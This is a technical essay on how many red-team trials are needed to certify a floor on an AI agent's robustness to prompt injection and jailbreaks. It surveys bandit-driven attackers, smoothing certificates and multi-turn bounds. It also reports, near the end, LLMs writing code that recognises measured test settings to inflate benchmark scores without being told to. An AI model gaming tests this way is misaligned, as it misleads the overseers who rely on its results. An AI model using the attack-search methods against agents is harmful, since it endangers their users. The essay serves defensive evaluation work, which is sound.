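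The weakness of this approach is that it only covers attacks on a list, and the tester has to run 299 trials for each one. Lists of attacks on an agent grow quickly. If the attacker can choose one of the 50 texts after seeing which of ten kinds of task the agent is doing, the tester has to check 500 combinations, which takes 149,500 trials. If the attacker can send three of the texts in a row to an agent that remembers them, there are 125,000 sequences, which take about 37 million trials. Even then, the floor does not cover a reworded invoice attack, because the new wording is not on the list.

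### Relying on an attacker that searches well

The tester could instead let the attacker choose freely from the list and rely on a theorem about how well it chooses. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The attacker's regret is the difference between the number of successful attacks it would have expected from using the best attack on every trial and the number it could expect from the attacks it chose. If the agent's success rate against each attack is fixed, the regret over T trials is the sum of p_t − p*, so

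p* = average of the p_t − regret/T

A martingale bound gives a floor on the average, and subtracting an upper bound on regret/T from that floor gives a floor on p*. For example, if the average is at least 98% and the regret is at most one percentage point per trial, p* is at least 97%. An attacker that adapts better has less regret, so less needs to be subtracted.

Machine-learning theorists have long combined the same two steps. *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) studies programs that learn from examples one at a time. Such a program predicts each answer with its current rule, then sees the correct answer and may change the rule. The current rule's true error rate minus its loss on the next example is a martingale difference, so the paper applies Azuma-Hoeffding to the average error rate of all the rules the program used.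 It uses the version for absolute values, which has a wider margin. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) rewrites this bound as the loss of the best fixed rule plus regret/T plus the margin.

In a red-team exercise, the attacks take the place of the rules, and the fresh tasks that of the examples. The theorists use low regret to show that a program learned almost as well as it could have, while the tester uses it to show that the best attack on the list does little better than the attacks used in the exercise.

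Exp3 is a standard bandit algorithm. It gives each attack a weight, picks attacks at random with probabilities based on the weights, and updates the weights after each trial. Over T trials with K attacks, its expected regret is at most a constant times √(TK·ln K). The table shows how many trials it takes to bring regret/T down to 0.01 for 50 attacks.

| Algorithm | Constant in the main term | Guarantee | Trials |
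|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, best known constant | 1.41 | on average | 3.9 million |
| Exp3, original analysis | 2.63 | on average | 13 million |
| Exp3-IX | 2.83 | with 95% probability | 34 million |
| Exp3.P | 5.15 | with 95% probability | 92 million |

The constants for the first and third rows come from *Explore no more* (2015), which introduces the guarantee for Exp3-IX. Those for the last row come from *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012). With this many trials, the martingale margin is negligible, at most 0.06 percentage points. Splitting delta equally between the regret bound and the martingale bound raises the figure for Exp3-IX to 38 million.

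The guarantees for plain Exp3 apply to the average over all the ways the exercise could have gone. In any one exercise, the attacker may have been unlucky early on and neglected the invoice attack. The regret can't be negative when the success rates are fixed, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. But getting the regret term down to 0.01 this way would take 1.6 billion trials. A certificate with 95% confidence needs an algorithm like Exp3-IX, whose guarantee holds with high probability.

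Exp3-IX is inefficient for a fixed agent and a list of 50 attacks. Running each attack 15,000 times, or 750,000 trials in total, gives a Hoeffding margin of one percentage point for each attack, whatever the success rates are. Exp3-IX needs about 45 times as many trials because its guarantee also covers success rates that change from trial to trial. The guarantee still holds if the developers keep updating the agent during the exercise, but the floor then applies to the attack that would have done best over the whole period and may not hold for the latest version.

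When an agent has memory, the attacker's earlier choices can change how well later attacks work. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) warns that a bound on the usual form of expected regret may not apply in this case. High-probability bounds do apply, but they compare the chosen attack with the alternatives on the history that occurred. Suppose an attack works only after five friendly emails from the same sender. If the attacker never sends five in a row, the attack looks harmless on every trial, and the regret can be small even though the attack would have succeeded after five. To cover this attack, the tester has to put the whole sequence on the list as one attack.

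### Bandit algorithms in current red-teaming tools

Some red-teaming tools already use bandit algorithms, but their guarantees would not support a useful floor. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten versions of an attacking LLM, each for one style of attack, such as slang, role play or emotional manipulation. A bandit algorithm picks a style, the corresponding attacker writes a prompt, and a safety model judges the target's reply. Given ten prompts per harmful instruction, one version of the tool got at least one unsafe answer from GPT-4o for 93% of the instructions.

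Ziakas and colleagues define regret and mention the strong theoretical guarantees of UCB, one of their two algorithms, but they do not compute a bound for their exercise. The other algorithm picks a style at random in a tenth of all trials, however long it runs, so its regret per trial does not shrink to zero unless all the styles work equally well. The exercise was also far too short to give a useful bound. It had 1,040 trials per target model, with ten prompts for each of 104 test instructions. Even if Exp3 and Exp3-IX learned across all of those trials, with ten styles Exp3's bound on expected regret would be 21 percentage points per trial, and Exp3-IX's 95% bound would be 76 points.

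A guarantee for this tool would also cover only the ten styles. The success rate for a style is an average over the prompts that its attacker writes, so an agent could withstand 99% of role-play prompts and still fail every time against one of them.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) works with a much larger class. Its tool builds instructions for an attacking LLM from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. With one request and two tactics per instruction, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. In each trial, the tool draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network picks the one it predicts will work best, with some randomness for exploration. The network learns from the result and generalizes to similar texts.

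If the tool treated every combination as a separate attack, Exp3 would need about 5 × 10^18 trials to bring its expected regret to one percentage point. The network makes the search practical by relying on similar texts having similar effects, but Zymet and colleagues give no bound on what it misses. Their tool also never reuses an instruction that has worked, because they want a varied collection of attacks. That makes sense for gathering training data, but the usual regret guarantees compare the attacker with one that repeats the best attack on every trial.

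### Drawing attacks from a generator

When the class is too large to list, the tester can still sample from it. Suppose an LLM with a fixed prompt writes attacks independently, and the tester draws 299 of them. Assume for now that the tester knows the agent's exact success rate against each one. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the attacks this LLM would write are worse than the worst of the 299. If more than 1% were worse, each draw would have had more than a 1% chance of producing one, and the chance that all 299 draws missed would be below 5%.

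The tester does not know the exact success rates, and estimating 299 of them would take many trials. Drawing 30,000 attacks and using each one once, on a fresh task, takes fewer. If the agent passes every trial, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the generator's attacks push the agent's success rate to 99% or below. If 1% or more did, a randomly drawn attack would have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, and the agent would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 trials.

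This claim is about a quantile, but an attacker does not have to choose attacks in the same proportions as the generator. If one attack in 1,000 always works, the claim can be correct while p* is zero. An attacker who runs the same generator needs about 1,000 attempts to find such an attack and can then use it every time.

Zymet and colleagues show how much selection can matter. As a baseline, they made 10,000 attacks on Llama-3-70B from randomly drawn combinations of requests and tactics, and 876 succeeded. If the draws were independent, this gives a floor of 90.8% on the share of randomly composed attacks that the model withstands. When their tool selected combinations from the same collection, 4,500 of 10,000 attacks succeeded, so the model withstood 55%.

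The tester can reduce this problem by using a stronger generator, perhaps one that has learned from an earlier exercise. But the quantile then refers to the new generator's output, and an attacker can select from that output too.

### Proving a bound for every attack in a class

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody ran. The best-known method for getting such a proof is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. A small change to the input cannot shift this average much, because the noise sometimes hides the change.

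*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to safety detectors, which are LLMs prompted to classify a user's request as safe or unsafe. The system makes many copies of a request and, in one version, hides each token (a word or part of a word) with a probability of 10%. Another model repairs the damaged copies. The detector then classifies each repaired copy, and the request's score is the share classified as unsafe.

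Suppose an attacker replaces two tokens in a harmful request to get it past the detector. In 1% of the copies (0.1 × 0.1), the noise hides both of these positions, so those copies are no different from copies of the original request. At worst, the attacker can change the verdict on the other 99%. If the original request had a score of 99.5%, its score after the attack is therefore at least 0.5%. In general, if the noise hides each token with probability b and the attacker replaces k tokens,

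score after the attack ≥ score before it − (1 − b^k)

This worst-case bound holds for every choice of two tokens and every replacement, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. But a guaranteed score of 0.5% is useful only if the system blocks requests that score that low. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or 46 unsafe verdicts per million copies. They chose this value by testing harmless prompts, but note that those tests do not establish how often the detector would block harmless requests in general.

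With a threshold of 10%, the formula cannot certify even one replaced token, because the score before the attack would have to be 100%. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their results with this threshold, the average number of replacements they could certify fell to zero.

The formula is also why the method needs so many samples. To cover four replaced tokens, the tester has to show that the original score is above 99.99%, but a perfect result on 10,000 copies supports a floor of only 99.95% at the 99% confidence level that Chen and colleagues use. They made one million copies of each request and certified 50 requests for each combination of model and noise. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs.

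With GPT-4o as the detector and noise that replaces tokens instead of hiding them, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. With more noise and a block of padding after the request, certificates for a Llama-3-8B detector covered an average of 6.41 replacements within the noisy region. These certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens, so they would not cover an attack that adds a sentence of, say, 20 tokens to an invoice.

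Better mathematics would not help much as long as the class of attacks is defined by the number of replaced tokens. A harmful request may depend on just two words, one for the action and one for its target. Replacing both can make the request harmless, and a good detector should then let it through. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could replace in each request without being able to remove its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, so the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o is already close to the highest value that would make sense. An attacker can also reword a request completely without changing what it asks for, so the number of replaced tokens is a poor measure of how different two attacks are.

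Each certificate also covers only one request. To get a success rate, the tester has to combine the proof with random sampling. For example, a company could randomly draw 299 malicious emails from a large collection and certify that its filter would still catch each one after any two replacements. The company could then be 95% confident that the filter would catch about 99% of the collection under the worst such changes. At a million copies per email, this takes 299 million classifications. The floor also covers only close variants of emails in the collection.

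### Extending a bound to several turns

Smoothing certificates cover one message, but many attacks develop over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple argument to extend them to multiple turns. Suppose that in every safe state, and for every message the attacker may send, the conversation stays safe for another turn with probability at least p. Then it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k.

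The attacker can see the whole conversation and adapt each message to it. As with campaign survival, the turns need not be independent. If p is 95%, the floor is 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20. A floor of 90% for 15 turns requires a p of 99.3%.

Liu and colleagues prove that this formula is the best possible without further assumptions. In some systems, every reply is safe with probability p whatever the attacker writes, so the chance of surviving k turns is exactly p^k. To get higher bounds, they divide conversations into groups they call modes and use separate probabilities for staying within a mode and for switching modes. In one of their examples, the floor for 20 turns rises from 12% to 24% because the model is very safe within each mode and the conversation changes mode only three times.

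All of this depends on p, which their experiments do not establish. They grouped 500 harmless conversations into four modes by similarity. For each mode, they made 100 random prompt edits of up to five characters each and used the share of safe replies as the probability of staying safe within the mode. That share estimates an average over random edits, while the theorem needs the minimum over all allowed edits and all safe states. An attacker would look for the worst edit, and 100 random edits may well miss it.

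The estimate would be too weak even if the average were enough. If all 100 replies are safe, the Clopper-Pearson floor on the average is 97%, which gives only 74% over ten turns. The true minimum could also be very low for a model that is safe in most conversations, because the safe states include those where the attacker has already brought the model close to giving a harmful answer.

For GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues report a floor of 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. Their results for a Llama-2 model also conflict with the formula behind these figures. The formula multiplies the bound based on modes by another factor of at most one for each change of mode, so the result should never be higher than that bound. At five turns, they report 36% from the combined formula and 34% from modes alone. The combined figure is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns.

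They tested the floors with conversations that gradually approach a harmful request, in the style of an attack called Crescendo. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones. Both figures are above the reported floors, but this is little evidence that the floors are correct, because the attack was weak. The conversations followed fixed templates, whereas the original Crescendo adapts to the model's replies. According to Liu and colleagues, the original succeeded nearly every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. They state that their formal guarantee covers only small edits to given messages, so it would not apply to such an attack even if they had the correct p.

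### Why open-ended language needs structure

Agent B from the earlier argument withstands every email except one. Testing every email on the list would find that email. A regret bound covers the email only if it is on the list, and the number of trials grows with the length of the list. Random sampling can miss the email and bounds only how common such emails are. Smoothing rules out agent B for small changes, because the noise prevents the system from behaving very differently on two nearly identical messages.

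None of these is enough for attacks in ordinary language, because nobody can list every email that an attacker might write. Under the lower bound of Kaufmann and colleagues, each attack on the list adds at least 264 to the number of trials needed to show that none is bad, so the number of trials grows without limit as the list does.

To get around this, the tester would need a rule that connects untested emails to tested ones. If the tester could place every email on a map so that the agent's success rate hardly changed within any small region, testing one email per region would be enough. Zymet and colleagues already describe each request and tactic with ten numbers that reflect its meaning. But if each dimension of a ten-dimensional map had to be divided into ten intervals, the map would have 10 billion regions, and running 299 trials in each would require about 3 trillion trials.

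Evidence also suggests that LLMs do not respond this smoothly. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with text they had optimised token by token, and succeeded 88% of the time. When they stopped ensuring that the model would split the text into the same tokens as during optimisation, the success rate fell to 9%. An extra space can change the tokens, so a harmless email may look almost identical to one that defeats the agent.

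A developer can sometimes create the missing structure by limiting what the agent can do. If the invoice agent cannot make payments, no email can make it pay a fraudulent invoice, and the developer knows this without running trials. But an attacker may still be able to stop the agent from doing its job, so the restriction doesn't put a floor under the agent's success rate.

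## What each bound costs in trials

All figures below are for 95% confidence. A floor on the average over the attacks run requires no assumption about untested attacks, and 299 trials can be enough to put it at 99%. With the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, the same floor requires almost 15,000 trials. The version for absolute values doubles the margin, so it requires almost 60,000.

### When the agent never fails

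The table shows how many consecutive trials the agent must pass before each bound gives the stated floor. The all-or-nothing bet is the martingale bound for a campaign without failures.

| Bound | Valid if attacks adapt? | Floor of 95% | Floor of 99% | Floor of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | No | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| All-or-nothing bet | Yes | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Formula for F failures, λ = 0.5 | Yes | 151 | 760 | 7,613 |
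| Azuma-Hoeffding | Yes | 600 | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding, absolute values | Yes | 2,397 | 59,915 | 5,991,465 |

For a floor of 99%, Clopper-Pearson and the all-or-nothing bet both require 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1. Azuma-Hoeffding requires a margin of at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²) = 14,978.7.

Adaptive attacks don't increase the number of trials needed here, since the all-or-nothing bet requires the same number as Clopper-Pearson. The difference between 299 and 14,979 trials comes from how the bounds handle an agent that rarely fails. This gap widens as the target rises. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as many trials with the all-or-nothing bet and a hundred times as many with Azuma-Hoeffding.

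The all-or-nothing bet is risky because a single failure leaves the tester with no floor, and an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The formula for F failures with λ at 0.5 requires 760 trials if the agent never fails, but each failure adds only about 127 more.

### When some trials fail

Suppose the agent passes 980 of 1,000 trials. The last column below shows how many trials each bound would need to match the Clopper-Pearson floor if the agent kept failing 2% of the time.

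| Bound | Floor after 1,000 trials | Trials needed for a 97.1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (independent trials only) | 97.1% | 1,000 |
| Formula for F failures, λ = 0.5 | 96.7% | about 2,070 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding | 94.1% | about 18,800 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding, absolute values | 90.3% | about 75,100 |

In the row for F failures, ln(20) + 0.5 × 20 is 13.0. Dividing by 1,000 trials gives 0.0130, and 1 − exp(−0.0130) is 0.0129. Dividing that by 1 − exp(−0.5), which is 0.393, gives a limit of 3.3% on the average failure rate.

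Once there are failures, a bound that allows for adaptive attacks needs about twice as many trials as Clopper-Pearson in this example. Part of the increase comes from letting the tester stop at any time, which Clopper-Pearson doesn't allow. Azuma-Hoeffding needs nine times as many trials as that adaptive bound.

### The least that any method could need

Could a cleverer inequality do much better? Abraham Wald, who developed sequential analysis in the 1940s, found a lower limit on the expected number of trials for any test that has to tell two success rates apart. Suppose the test has to distinguish an agent with a 99% success rate from one with 98%, and may be wrong 5% of the time in each direction. If the true rate is 99%, the expected number of trials is at least

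[0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95)] / [0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02)] = 2.65/0.00312 ≈ 850

The denominator is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates. If the true rate is 98%, the limit is about 680 trials. The limit for independent trials also applies to methods for adaptive attacks, because the red team might use the same attack throughout.

Wald's own test comes close to this limit. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.98 after each pass and halves it after each failure. If the score reaches 20, the tester certifies a floor of 98%, and if it falls to 1/20, the tester stops without certifying the agent. For an agent that passes 99% of the time, the test takes roughly 900 trials on average.

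The certificate from this test also holds against adaptive attacks. The test certifies using the formula for F failures, with λ at about 0.70. If the average failure rate over the attacks run were 2% or more, the gambler's wealth in the proof of that formula would be at least the score. The score could therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of exercises, however the team chose its attacks.

Hsu and Shekhar arrive at the same divergence by looking for the best bet. They use a general result that the valid bet whose evidence grows fastest on average is the likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the closest one the tester wants to rule out. In this example, that ratio is Wald's score.

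If the trials are independent and their number is fixed in advance, Clopper-Pearson needs about 1,570 trials and allows up to 22 failures. Azuma-Hoeffding needs about 19,300 trials, roughly twelve times as many, to give the same agent the same 95% chance of a certificate. It allows for a variance of 0.25 per trial, as for a fair coin, whereas the variance at a 98% success rate is 0.0196, about a thirteenth of that. Most of the extra trials are therefore needed because Azuma-Hoeffding ignores the low variance, and very few because it allows the attacks to adapt.

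If the target is a success rate of at least 99%, Wald's limit is about 390 trials for an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time and 264 for one that always succeeds.

### How the target changes the bill

The 299 trials set a floor on the average over the attacks run. A buyer who wants a floor of 99% for each of ten rounds needs 299 trials per round, or 2,990 in all, with no failures. A floor of 99% on the survival rate over ten rounds takes 299 complete campaigns. That is also 2,990 trials if each round has one task, but 299,000 if each round has 100 tasks.

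The same 2,990 trials can support two different claims, depending on how the tester divides them. In one long campaign, the red team sees 2,691 results before it designs its last round. If the agent never fails, its average success rate was above 99% in every round, but the floor on its survival rate is only 5% because the tester ran a single campaign. If the agent instead survives 299 short campaigns, the floor on its survival rate is 99%, but if the tester resets the attacker each time, the attacker never sees more than nine results. Neither arrangement shows that the agent would usually survive a long campaign against a team with thousands of results to learn from.

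Azuma-Hoeffding requires many more trials for all of these claims. It takes 14,979 trials for the average, about 265,000 for all ten rounds, and about 150,000 for survival with one task per round.

### From trials to computing time

Thousands of trials need not take long with small models. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 ten-round campaigns in about 3.5 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each campaign ended at the first wrong choice, so the agent made about 4,200 choices instead of the possible 10,000. The run averaged about three seconds per choice, including the time to write and judge the tools.

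A good agent takes longer to test because its campaigns run to the end. At three seconds per choice, a campaign that the agent survives takes 30 seconds, compared with an average of 13 seconds in this test. The 299 clean campaigns needed for a floor of 99% would take 2.5 hours. The 14,979 that Azuma-Hoeffding requires would take more than five days.

Choosing a tool is only one step in each task. If the invoice agent needed five minutes per task, 299 tasks would take 25 hours one after another, and 14,979 would take 52 days. The tester can run the tasks within a round in parallel, but an adaptive red team has to wait for one round's results before designing the next.

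The cost of extra precision depends on how often the agent fails. For an agent that never fails, doubling the trials halves the gap between the floor and 100%, so 598 passes give a floor of 99.5%. For an agent that fails often, the width of the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Yeon and colleagues report that their interval for distractor tools narrowed from 9.4 points after 500 campaigns to 6.3 after 1,000. Halving it again would take about 4,000 campaigns, or 14 hours. (Those widths seem too large for an agent that survived 18% of its campaigns. Clopper-Pearson should give four or five points after 1,000.)

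At that stage, a better attacker may be worth more than additional campaigns. Going from 1,000 campaigns to 2,000 tightened the ceiling by only 2%. Informing the attacker made a larger difference when Yeon and colleagues tested a retriever that removes near-duplicate tools before drawing up the shortlist. The ceiling on survival was 45% against an attacker that knew nothing about this defence, and it fell to 24% when the attacking LLM took the defence into account.

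The developer also has to repeat the trials whenever the agent's surroundings change. Yeon and colleagues suggest running a quick check after each update to the collection of tools. It compares the shortlists for a set of test requests before and after the update, and counts the requests whose shortlist no longer includes the suitable tool. The developer repeats the full certification only if the change exceeds a chosen threshold. This would save a lot of computing, but the check covers only the retriever. An update could add one very persuasive tool while leaving the shortlists almost unchanged.

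### What developers' trial counts could support

Some developers publish enough detail about their prompt-injection tests for a reader to compute a floor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, 200 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 in each of 129 browser scenarios.

The table covers the model with extended thinking on. A trial passes if the attack fails, whether or not the agent finishes its task. The floors on attempts come from the formula for F failures with λ = 0.5, and the floors on scenarios come from Clopper-Pearson.

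| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attacks | Floor on the average over attempts | Scenarios with a successful attack | Floor on scenarios withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | about 45 of 8,000 | 99.2% | 13 of 40 | 53% |
| Coding, injection detectors on | about 14 of 8,000 | 99.7% | 4 of 40 | 79% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | about 15 of 2,800 | 99.0% | 1 of 14 | 70% |
| Browser, no safeguards | about 48 of 1,290 | 94.7% | 11 of 129 | 86% |
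| Browser, strongest safeguards | 0 of 1,290 | 99.4% | 0 of 129 | 97.7% |

A floor on the average over attempts applies to the attacks Anthropic ran in these scenarios. For the browser test with the strongest safeguards, that floor would be 99.8% if the tester had committed to the all-or-nothing bet beforehand. A floor on scenarios applies to new scenarios in which an attacker gets 200 attempts, or 10 in the browser. It holds only if the tested scenarios were drawn independently, which is doubtful for a curated set.

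More attempts per scenario would raise the floor on scenarios only slightly. Even if every attack failed, 14 scenarios could support a floor of only 81%, and 40 could support 93%. *CELEUS* has the same limitation with benchmark questions. To extend a result from a fixed pool to new questions, it adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool, so grading more answers from that pool cannot reduce it. For a pool of 40, that margin alone would be more than 21 points.

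The success rate of a single attack can also be a poor guide to what happens over many attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success within 25 attempts would be 99%. The reported chance was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, presumably because the model withstood every attack in some scenarios and failed easily in others. A tester who wants a lower bound on the chance that an agent survives a campaign therefore has to run whole campaigns and cannot calculate the bound from the single-attempt rate.

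Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which it selected because they worked on several models in a public competition. The chance of a successful attack was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. These attacks came from a fixed list, so the results are little evidence of how often a team that designs new attacks for Opus 5 would succeed.

For Claude Fable 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic ran largely the same agent safety tests. In the prompt-injection tests, a safeguard could block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8, as it would in Anthropic's products. Any floor from these results would apply to the combined system, so a customer who used Fable 5.1 without the safeguard and fallback could not rely on that floor.

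TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent reads. The floor each rate supports depends on the number of attempts. A rate of 3.77% would give a floor of 94.6% with 1,000 attempts and 95.7% with 10,000, using the best λ for each. For the direct attacks, one success in 2,000 attempts would give a floor of 99.6% with λ at 0.5.

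OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The formula for F failures could produce a floor from the number of attempts and successes in the new rounds, but a comparison between two models does not provide a floor for either.

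## Which conditions real red-team exercises break

A tester can apply a bound correctly and still report the wrong floor if the exercise breaks the bound's conditions. A floor on one agent's success rate on new tasks requires a fresh task and a result for every trial, correct scores, and an agent that stays the same. Errors that make the floor too high matter most, because they can lead a company to deploy an unsafe agent.

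### Reused tasks

Realistic tasks take work to write, so testers often reuse a fixed set. Suppose the red team attacks the invoice agent on the same 100 tasks in all ten rounds. The team knows which task comes next, so p_t is the agent's chance of passing that task. The outcome minus p_t still averages zero, and the martingale floor is still valid for these 100 tasks under the attacks used, though it may be wrong for new tasks.

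The direction of the error depends on who learns from the task set. An attack may work only because it names a supplier who appears in task 17. If the red team collects such tricks, the agent looks worse than it would on new tasks, so a floor is conservative but a ceiling may be too low. If the developer patches the agent to distrust that one supplier, the agent passes task 17 but stays just as vulnerable to attacks that name other suppliers, so the floor is too high.

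Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis. An analyst who fixes m questions in advance needs data that grows only with the logarithm of m. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that if each question may depend on earlier answers, plain averages over the same data can require an amount proportional to m. The standard remedy, fresh data for every question, requires about as much. They prove that adding random noise to each answer reduces the requirement to roughly the square root of m, because the noise hides the influence of any single data point. If the questions come in r rounds, another of their methods needs data proportional to r times the logarithm of m, about as much as using a fresh set for every round.

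*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that it takes little skill to inflate a score on a reused test set. In a machine-learning competition, entrants submit predicted labels and see their score on a hidden test set. Suppose the hidden labels are coin tosses. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions, the combined entry scores about 57% on the test set but will still score 50% on new data. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

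The Ladder is a leaderboard rule that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. With this rule, the leaderboard's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. A red-team exercise could use the same rule and tell the developer a patched agent's score only when it is clearly better than the last score reported.

### The price of feedback

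A tester who has to reuse tasks can also widen the margin to allow for what the developer has learned. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain how much. Receiving k bits of information about the test results can lead the developer to at most 2^k different versions of the agent. Each version has a small chance of scoring too well by luck, so the total chance of error is at most 2^k times the limit for a single version.

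Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, turns an argument of this kind into a margin for a set of N tasks drawn at random before the exercise:

margin = √( ((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2N) )

With 1,000 tasks and no feedback, the margin is 4.3 points, slightly wider than Hoeffding's 3.9. Suppose the developer tests ten versions on the same tasks. If the tester reveals only whether each version beat the previous best, the feedback totals ten bits and the margin is 7.3 points. Revealing the number of passes each time takes about 100 bits and widens the margin to 19 points. If the developer sees the result on every task, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the floor is useless.

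These margins allow for the worst any developer could do. Gallego proves that, apart from a constant factor, no smaller margin would be safe in general, even if the developer sees only one-bit comparisons. Suppose an agent can recognise which of m equally common kinds of task it is facing, and a developer can raise its success rate by s on some kinds while lowering it by s on others. Any test set contains more of some kinds than others by chance. After m/2 comparisons, the developer knows enough to favour the over-represented kinds. Doing so leaves the agent's success rate on new tasks unchanged but raises its expected score on the test set by at least (s/8)·√(m/N).

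In simulations, the inflation was about 4.4 times this minimum. At that rate, an agent that truly passes 90% of tasks would score about 92.8% after 125 comparisons, given 1,000 tasks of 250 kinds and an s of 10 points. Gallego checked the analysis's 46 theorems in the proof assistant Lean, taking Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities as given.

### Does this happen without a cheat?

Gallego found that LLMs write programs that recognise a test and treat it specially, even without any instruction to game the test, and calls this fingerprinting. Three models wrote programs for graphics processors in 22 tasks. An automatic search kept each new version only if it ran faster on a few measured settings, and Gallego then timed the winner on a setting the search had never measured. Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 (30%) did not keep their gain on the new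 setting. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower than the original on the new one.

An audit traced nine of the 16 failures to special treatment of the measured settings, and two more to programs that gave wrong results outside them. Two others were harmless because the new setting left almost no room for improvement. The 30% also leaves out some cases, because three task descriptions had disclosed the hidden setting by mistake and some programs passed the final check with code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated one of these searches, GPT-5.5's gain on the hidden setting became a 32% loss.

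These programs were not agents under attack. The search also had only a few measured settings per task and very detailed feedback, which makes fingerprinting easy. A developer who patches an agent against a published list of attacks may work under similar conditions.

Experience with ordinary benchmarks is more reassuring. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings hardly changed because there had been little overfitting to correct. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites several studies in which reusing a test set did less harm than worst-case theory predicts.

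Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, mention similar evidence from more than a hundred competitions but doubt that it carries over to tests with many criteria. They simulated attacks on four LLM benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it finished first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. When the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the figure rose to 95%. A red-team report that lists results by scenario and type of attack gives a developer this richer feedback.

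In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a fix for developers who have to reuse a set. The developer learns only whether each change is accepted, and the method divides delta among all possible sequences of decisions. They tested it on an LLM that proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. Every change their method accepted was a real improvement, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not. The final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

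The drawback is that the method misses small improvements. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, proposes one patch per round and has had three accepted by round 10. A patch that changes the outcome on 5% of tasks would have to raise the success rate by about four percentage points to be accepted reliably, so it would have to help on nearly every task it affects.

The safest repair is to hold back some tasks that neither the developer nor the red team sees until the agent is final. For a floor of 99%, 299 such tasks are enough if the agent passes them all.

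### An agent patched between rounds

Martingale bounds still hold if the agent changes during the exercise, but the floor then applies to an average over its versions. Suppose the invoice agent passes 99% of trials in rounds 1 to 9. The developer then adds a patch against the invoice attack that also makes the agent reject many genuine invoices, and its success rate falls to 85%. The average over ten rounds of equal length is 97.6%, but customers get the version that passes 85%. If the patch had worked, the average would have understated the new version's success rate. In either case, only trials on the final version can count towards its floor.

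The red team also has to be free to try new attacks on that version. Replaying only the attacks from earlier rounds tests whether the patches stop the attacks they were written for, and the resulting floor will be too high for an attacker who adapts to the patches.

Starting again with each version creates a further problem, because the developer can keep trying until one passes by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 98.9% has a 3.7% chance of passing 299 trials in a row, which would give it a floor of 99%. If the developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes all 299 trials is 53%, even with fresh tasks every time.

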